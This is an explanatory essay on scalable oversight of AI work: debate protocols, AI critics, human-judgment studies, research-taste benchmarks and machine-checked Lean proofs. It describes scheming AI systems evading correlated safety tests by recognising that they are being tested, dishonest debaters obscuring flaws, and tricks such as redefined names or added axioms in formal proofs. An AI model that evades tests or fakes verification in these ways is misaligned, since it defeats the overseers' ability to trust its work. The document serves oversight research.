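In 2021 OpenAI applied a similar scheme to whole books. A version of its GPT-3 model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People judging a step had to read only the text that went into it, so they could give the model feedback without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched human-written ones in quality for about 5% of the books, and often read like lists of events. This may be partly due to the method. A summary written from chapter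 2 alone can leave out a knife in a drawer that turns out to matter in chapter 20, and later steps, which work only from the summaries, can't restore it. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they don't need to work this way, but a person checking the summary still has to read the whole novel.

### What happens to the errors

Suppose 20 reviewers each check one part of a piece of work, and 30% of the flaws lie between parts. If the reviewers catch 90% of the flaws within parts but none between them, they find 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all flaws. Even if they caught every flaw within their parts, the total would rise only to 70%. Adding one person who looks only at how the parts connect, and who catches 40% of the flaws there, would instead raise it from 63% to 75%.

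False alarms accumulate too. If each of the 20 reviewers has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound part, and one objection is enough to flag the work, they will flag sound work 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Adding a second reviewer for each part can reduce misses if either reviewer's objection is enough to flag the part, or false alarms if both must object.

| Reviewers for each part | Flaws caught | Sound work flagged |
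|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 64% |
| Two, and either can object | 69% | 87% |
| Two, and both must object | 57% | 5% |

A coordinator can check a flagged objection before deciding whether to reject the work. The 20 reviewers raise an average of one false objection per piece of sound work, which is a minor nuisance if the coordinator can settle it in two minutes and a serious burden if it takes a day. Ought's rule, by contrast, rejected a whole claim over one bad step, which helps explain why it rejected so many true ones.

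### When reviewers share a mistake

The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the two people who check a part have exactly the same blind spots, the second adds nothing, and all three rows become the same.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could undermine plans to have AI agents do research on AI safety. Under such a plan, agents and people gather evidence about whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. Somebody then has to combine the evidence into one estimate of the risk.

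Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming system. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the system can recognize when people are testing it, all three will miss it one time in ten. In that case, treating the tests as independent understates the risk by a factor of 100, even if each report gives its own error rate correctly. Reviewers who check the reports one at a time won't find this mistake, because it is in how the results were combined.

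Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and it took decades to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse in AI research, because copies of one model share their training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Other errors may be too strange for anyone to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the system under test that it is being tested.

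This is an argument about future systems rather than a measured result, and the researchers grant that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. They also note that science usually corrects its mistakes through further work. But they worry that a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

### Sending the reader to the disputed step

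Another drawback of dividing work evenly is that reviewers spend most of their time on parts that are sound. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to direct a person straight to the part in dispute. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and try to expose weaknesses in each other's case, and a person decides which one is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One AI writes a large change and another, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing what it does with that input. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), claiming that the library behaves differently. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and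 the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The person then has to check only which version is in use and doesn't have to understand the whole change.

An AI critic that showed related lines of code side by side could make delocalized defects much easier to find. In a study by Baum and colleagues, programmers found swapped arguments far more often in a short change, where the call appeared directly below the definition, than in a long one. Showing the call and definition together would make the long change more like the short one for that defect.

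### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works well when a critic who knows that an argument is wrong can show where. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem that had come up in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that both debaters know the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Mathematicians can face a similar problem when they have both a long proof of a theorem and a counterexample to it. Some step of the proof must be false, but the counterexample may not show which one.

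Suppose exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is false. The honest debater must choose one step to challenge and, not knowing which is false, picks at random. In 99 cases out of 100, the person judging the debate checks a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. Giving the steps to 100 reviewers wouldn't help if they found the false step as hard to recognize as the debaters did.

Small doubts can also add up without anyone being dishonest. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to accept each step and still doubt the conclusion.

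One 2024 reply requires debaters to write out their entire argument in a form a person could judge. For code, this would mean documentation that explains how and why every piece works and answers every plausible objection in advance. That avoids the problem but gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate shifts the burden of proof instead. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find an error in his estimates, Bob wins.

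In the example with one false step in 100, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which step is false either, she can't give a better estimate, and her argument fails, as it should. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using an amount of computing comparable to hers.

But some correct arguments also fail. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion depends on every one. Bob can still put each at 99%, and Alice may struggle to show that he is meaningfully wrong about any single step. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only "stable" arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect the conclusion. A programmer might make the argument for a piece of code stable by writing overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one test. The method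 seems poorly suited to long arguments in which every step has to be true.

The theory itself has been hard to check. An earlier draft had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected it. The theorem also assumes the human judge's answers are correct, so it can't establish whether debates help real people, who may be wrong.

### Debates in front of real people

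*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

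For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend one of the statements. Half of the time, that statement was the wrong one.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
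| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is encouraging but not conclusive. The percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92. With a group that size, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 68%, so it isn't clearly better than chance. The group also started well below 50%, while the people who questioned an adviser or answered a related question started at about 50%. Some of the improvement may just reflect a starting score that was low by chance.

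The related questions tested whether people had learned something about the topic or had only changed their minds about one statement. A person who read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked about an accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people who answered related questions were about as accurate as those who answered the original ones. But the accuracy of the related-question group could not be distinguished from guessing. The difference between the two groups could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result doesn't show that they did equally well.

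Here, people were right more often when they were more confident, unlike in the experiment where a new interface made people equally sure of right and wrong answers. After a debate, people were correct 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 28% of their judgments. An overseer could accept those and send the rest for further checks, although a quarter of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

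Voting raised accuracy the most. Discussion did not help people, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they talked in small groups following a debate. When the judges were AI models, panels of copies of one model tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right, and increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the concern about shared errors, since adding judges helps only if they contribute something different.

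### The hard comparison is with trusting the AI

When an adviser defends the wrong answer half of the time, people can easily do better than accepting everything it says. This is harder with the AI people consult in practice, because it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people overseeing a model that it was correct most of the time but not always. They found no overall advantage for either of the two aids they tested.

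In one of their studies, 192 people answered questions that were difficult for non-specialists. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, got 75% right by itself. Everyone could discuss the questions with it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed most, but not more accurate overall.

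When a model is usually right, it is hard for an aid to improve people's overall accuracy, because a small loss on the questions the model gets right can cancel a larger gain on those it gets wrong. If the model answers 75% of questions correctly, an aid that raises people's accuracy by 12 points on the questions it gets wrong breaks even if it lowers their accuracy by four points on the others. If the model answers 95% correctly, a one-point loss on the questions it gets right cancels a 19-point gain on the rest. An aid could still be worthwhile if wrong answers do far more damage than delays or unnecessary doubts.

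In the other study, people read long answers from the model and could check them online. Half also got the model's advice on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Having people look things up may therefore not be enough to catch an AI's errors, because research can strengthen a false belief as well as correct it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the model for more than one turn. The participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model with the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because people then know fewer things that the model doesn't.

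### AI critics

A critic is simpler than a debate because it only has to point out what is wrong with a piece of work. By 2024, experiments had found that AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps, but its judges were also AI models, so its findings apply to people only by analogy.

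A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some rounds the judge saw only this defence. In others it also saw a response from a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers tried five pairings of strong and weak models. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

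In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without verifying them. This explanation is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Where critics helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by seven to ten percentage points, and the share of correct ones they rejected stayed about the same. Good critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. A single independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit and took less work than further rounds of argument.

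A human reviewer may do better to ask an AI critic for one objection and a quick way to test it than to have a long exchange with it. If the critic suggests an input that would expose the flaw, the reviewer can run the program on it instead of trusting the critic. The reviewer can conclude less when the critic raises no objection, because it may have missed a flaw, especially if it had the same training as the model that wrote the code.

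### Judging which research is worth doing

Critics of code benefit from being able to run it. Many judgments that people might delegate to AI, such as choosing between research proposals, have no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments that people felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed, and they estimate that an expert would match the chosen answers for these pairs 77% of the time.

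The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Some errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

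The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard, however. Anthropic says it looked for cases where people agree because human judgment has to stand in for the truth on tasks like this. But people can agree and be wrong, as with journal referees. The researchers also spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal, with 90 minutes to rate each batch of 15 and another hour to discuss it. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. A model with a low score fails to predict these researchers' choices, but it may still be able to recognize good research.

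AI does much better when it can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Both designed experiments one after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The margin of error is wide, ranging from a slight advantage over the experts to more than a fourfold one.

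Choosing the next experiment is a different skill from choosing between proposals on paper, because a poor choice of experiment soon shows up in the results, while nobody may ever find out what a rejected proposal would have shown. People dividing a research project with AI therefore have better evidence for letting it design the next experiment than for letting it decide which proposals to drop.

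## Machine-checked proofs and the review of what was proved

Mathematicians can use a stricter test than expert opinion. If somebody writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and people need to review only what the proof claims to establish. In November 2026, mathematicians used this method to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, within about a day of its release. The proof was far too long for anyone to read.

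### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Suppose you want to prove in Lean that the sum of two odd numbers is even. That claim, written in Lean's notation, is the statement. Definitions fix what its words mean, for example that a number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Axioms are the few basic assumptions accepted without proof. The proof takes two odd numbers, 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, and shows that their sum is 2(j + k + 1). The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms, and theorems that have already passed the same check.

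The kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Machine checking catches the kind of mistake that is hardest for referees to find. If a lemma on page 3 holds only for odd numbers, a referee has to remember that restriction when the lemma is used again on page 40. In Lean, anyone who applies the lemma has to supply a proof that the number is odd, or the kernel rejects the step. The kernel checks every such connection, however far apart the two parts are. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but it doesn't add to a human reader's work as long as the statement stays the same.

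The Kepler conjecture was an early case where a machine-checked proof settled a question that referees could not. Thomas Hales began formalizing his proof in 2003, while the referees were still struggling to check it, and finished in 2014. He estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. Few theorems were worth that much labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

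### What a person still has to check

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example of a formal statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It needs the condition that a and b are greater than zero.

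People discover an error like this one when they try to prove the statement and can't. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If somebody had accidentally required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3, the statement would cover no numbers, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is almost as short in Lean. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all these other numbers have a real part of 1/2. Mathlib's version says that any complex number s meeting the first three conditions below also meets the fourth.

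| Part of the statement | Meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | That the library defines the zeta function correctly |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | That counting from n = 0 starts the list at −2 |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Why the statement has to exclude 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is 1/2 | That this is division of real numbers, since Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 for natural numbers |

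An early version of the statement lacked the third condition. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so `riemannZeta` has a value there that nobody chose. Fukui says that Buzzard and a colleague, Ellenberg, noticed that the early version depended on this value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the work behind Mathlib's formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98. The third condition now excludes 1 anyway.

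A mathematician who knows Lean can check the last three rows in minutes. The first row takes more work because it depends on a chain of definitions in Mathlib. Experts had examined those definitions long before anyone had a proof, though.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean. The accompanying four-page note did not contain the argument, and Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 450 lines an hour, which is fast for code review, one person would need about 19 years of full-time work to read the Lean files once.

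The Lean and Mathlib communities published the certification the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. The statement went through four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging any Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

| Buzzard's question | What people did |
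|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Relied on Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Rebuilt it on dozens of machines and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and had two programs compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's files |
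| Is the proof valid? | Ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers on the exported proof |

The comparison in the third row guards against the simple trick of redefining a familiar name in a file somewhere in the 17 million lines. A statement that looked like the Riemann hypothesis could then be something easy to prove.

People also listed the axioms the proof used, because a Lean file can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The fastest of Sutherland's independent checkers took just over three minutes to check the whole proof.

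Nobody read the proof as a referee would. The most important human review took place years earlier, when experts checked the library's definition of the zeta function. Fukui calls these experts the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem, although they could not have known this at the time.

Another proof of the same hypothesis appeared that day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after its release several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The draft was roughly as long as the longest proofs that referees see, but it was a tiny fraction of the size of the other proof, which mathematicians could already be sure of.

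### Can the checkers be wrong?

The kernel is a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 somebody used such a bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Extra checkers, like extra reviewers, help only if they don't all miss the same errors.

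Lean's developers responded by adding a different kind of checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner came to build it. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). But the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs con-leche. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language.

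Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, and so did the official kernel and checkers that other people had written separately. An error could in principle get past all of them, but this is much less likely than an error getting past a referee. The checks also ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, so a malicious file could not have interfered with them.

Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Even so, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

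### Correct proofs of something else

A more ordinary risk is that the kernel correctly accepts a proof of something other than what people think was proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a commutative algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper might assume it did.

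The written proofs in the 38 papers may be correct, but without a machine check, readers have no more assurance of that than they do with any other paper. Three papers without Lean code in the same release have already been retracted because of a sign error.

A much smaller audit found similar overstatements. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean.

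The written argument can be wrong even when the Lean code proves the right theorem. AI systems that translate a proof into Lean may prove the same result in a different way. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking it gives little evidence about whether the written one is correct.

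Definitions can cause the same trouble as statements. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library whose definition of "prime" covers only primes greater than 3. The library could then contain a valid proof that every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but anyone who took "prime" in its usual sense would be wrong about 2 and 3. Such a definition is harmless in the middle of a proof if the final statement doesn't depend on it, because the kernel has still checked that the final statement follows. It does harm when somebody uses the intermediate result elsewhere.

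Guu's own theorem takes only three lines to state. It links the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, to a function from a distant part of mathematics. To understand the statement, a reader has to look up the definitions of the Monster and several other objects in two large libraries. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for the backlog of definitions that nobody has checked but others keep building on. Each update to a library can add to this debt by changing a definition without breaking any proofs.

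The problem is bigger still for the classification of the finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in 2026. Xena reports that the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. A reader can skip nearly 98% of the code, but 5,600 lines is still 14 times the most that Smart Bear advises reviewing at once, and the definitions build on one another. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

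Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the theorem's list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof would not reveal a definition that let too many groups onto the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

An assumption can also be part of the theorem's statement. Lean will accept a proof that B is true if A is true, and its list of axioms won't mention A. Fukui, a psychiatrist, found such an assumption in his own 60-page proof about magic squares. A journal's reviewer had doubted the proof and suggested formalizing it. When Fukui did, he had to write out one claim he had passed over in the manuscript, and he saw that he had never proved it. He had shown that a certain kind of formula was not a perfect square as a formula,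 but he needed to show that its values were never squares. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

His theorem now holds only if that claim does. Anyone judging it can start with one claim instead of 60 pages, but a careless reader could still overlook that condition.

Besides reading a formal statement, people can test it, for example by proving that it implies something easier to inspect. Sutherland used other formal proofs to connect Alpöge's result to inequalities about whole numbers that don't mention the zeta function. In one of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + eᴴ ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A mistake in the library's definition of the zeta function would probably have caused the proofs of that connection to fail.

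### When the specification is the hard part

Programmers can use the same method. They write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and prove that the program meets it. For the text editor with the swapped arguments, part of the specification might be that a dragged column ends up where the user dropped it and the other columns keep their order. The faulty call to `columnMoved` would violate this, so the programmer could not complete the proof. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a test that moved a column by only one place would have missed the defect, because exchanging two neighbours gives the same result in either direction.

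The specification has to be right, though, and it is easy to leave something out. A program that sorts a list should return it in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Con-leche has an unusually simple job, and its main requirement fits in a sentence. A complete specification of a text editor would need many interacting requirements. For example, it would have to define whether "fifth place" counts hidden columns, and what happens if a column disappears while the user is dragging it. Defects in the specification would again be delocalized, because the relevant rules might be in different chapters, and a reviewer would have to notice that they conflict or that neither covers some case.

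Formal tools can help with some of this, since nobody can prove that a program meets two requirements that contradict each other. They can't supply a missing requirement or check whether a rule is the one the client wanted. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the code wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. If a programmer had copied the same mistake into the specification, a formal proof would have confirmed that the code matched the specification.

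So the benefit depends largely on how much shorter and simpler the specification is than the work. For the Riemann hypothesis, the difference is enormous. For a program that consists mostly of business rules, the specification may be nearly as long as the code and just as hard to review.

### Work without a formal statement

Much of what people ask AI systems to do has no formal statement. In the task about annual aquarium passes, a proof assistant could confirm that four ticket prices add up to the agent's total. It could not check whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up, or whether the family lived in Washington State, because those are facts about the world that somebody has to look up.

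Research outside pure mathematics usually mixes claims that can be formally proved with claims that can't. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make progress on a topic or a whole field. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take months. Lean can settle whether a theorem about optimization is true, but not whether the theorem is new or useful, or whether a model of a chemical reaction fits the reaction.

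Fukui draws the same boundary around medicine and the social sciences, where conclusions depend on data and measurement as well as logic. Whether an AI system is safe to release seems to be the same kind of question as those fields ask. Researchers could prove theorems about parts of the system, but the decision would still depend on whether their tests and assumptions matched how people would use it.

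Formal checking can still reduce how much people have to review. If a program has verified the arithmetic in a report, a reviewer can spend the time checking where the numbers came from.

### A proof that nobody understands

Some mathematicians would object that a certified proof leaves out most of what they want from a proof. William Thurston argued in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying and using it, and that formal verification of programs could never replace this process. Fukui recounts both arguments and calls the gap in understanding left by the Riemann proof an "understanding debt". Everyone can now rely on the theorem, but nobody can apply the proof's ideas to another problem until somebody understands why it works.

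Some mathematicians also complain about the pace. In September 2026, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark was "detrimental to the science of mathematics". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, broadly favour formalization but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They expect a badly run effort to do lasting damage.

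Not understanding a proof also makes it harder to review what was proved. A reader who follows the argument may notice that it proves slightly more or less than its statement suggests, or that it depends on a condition that won't hold in the next application. Someone who knows only that the kernel accepted the proof has to learn all of this from the statement. Relying on the statement is probably safe for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have studied since 1859, but it is less safe for a new theorem whose author, or the author's AI system, also chose how to state it.

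Certification helps people work towards understanding a proof, because they can rearrange it without worrying that they have broken it. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed every check the next day. At 450 lines an hour, one person could read it in about a month, but when it came out, its description said that "No mathematician has read it through".

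Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the argument for human readers, with help from several AI models. Its second version was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which the guide itself fully proved. Three other mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.
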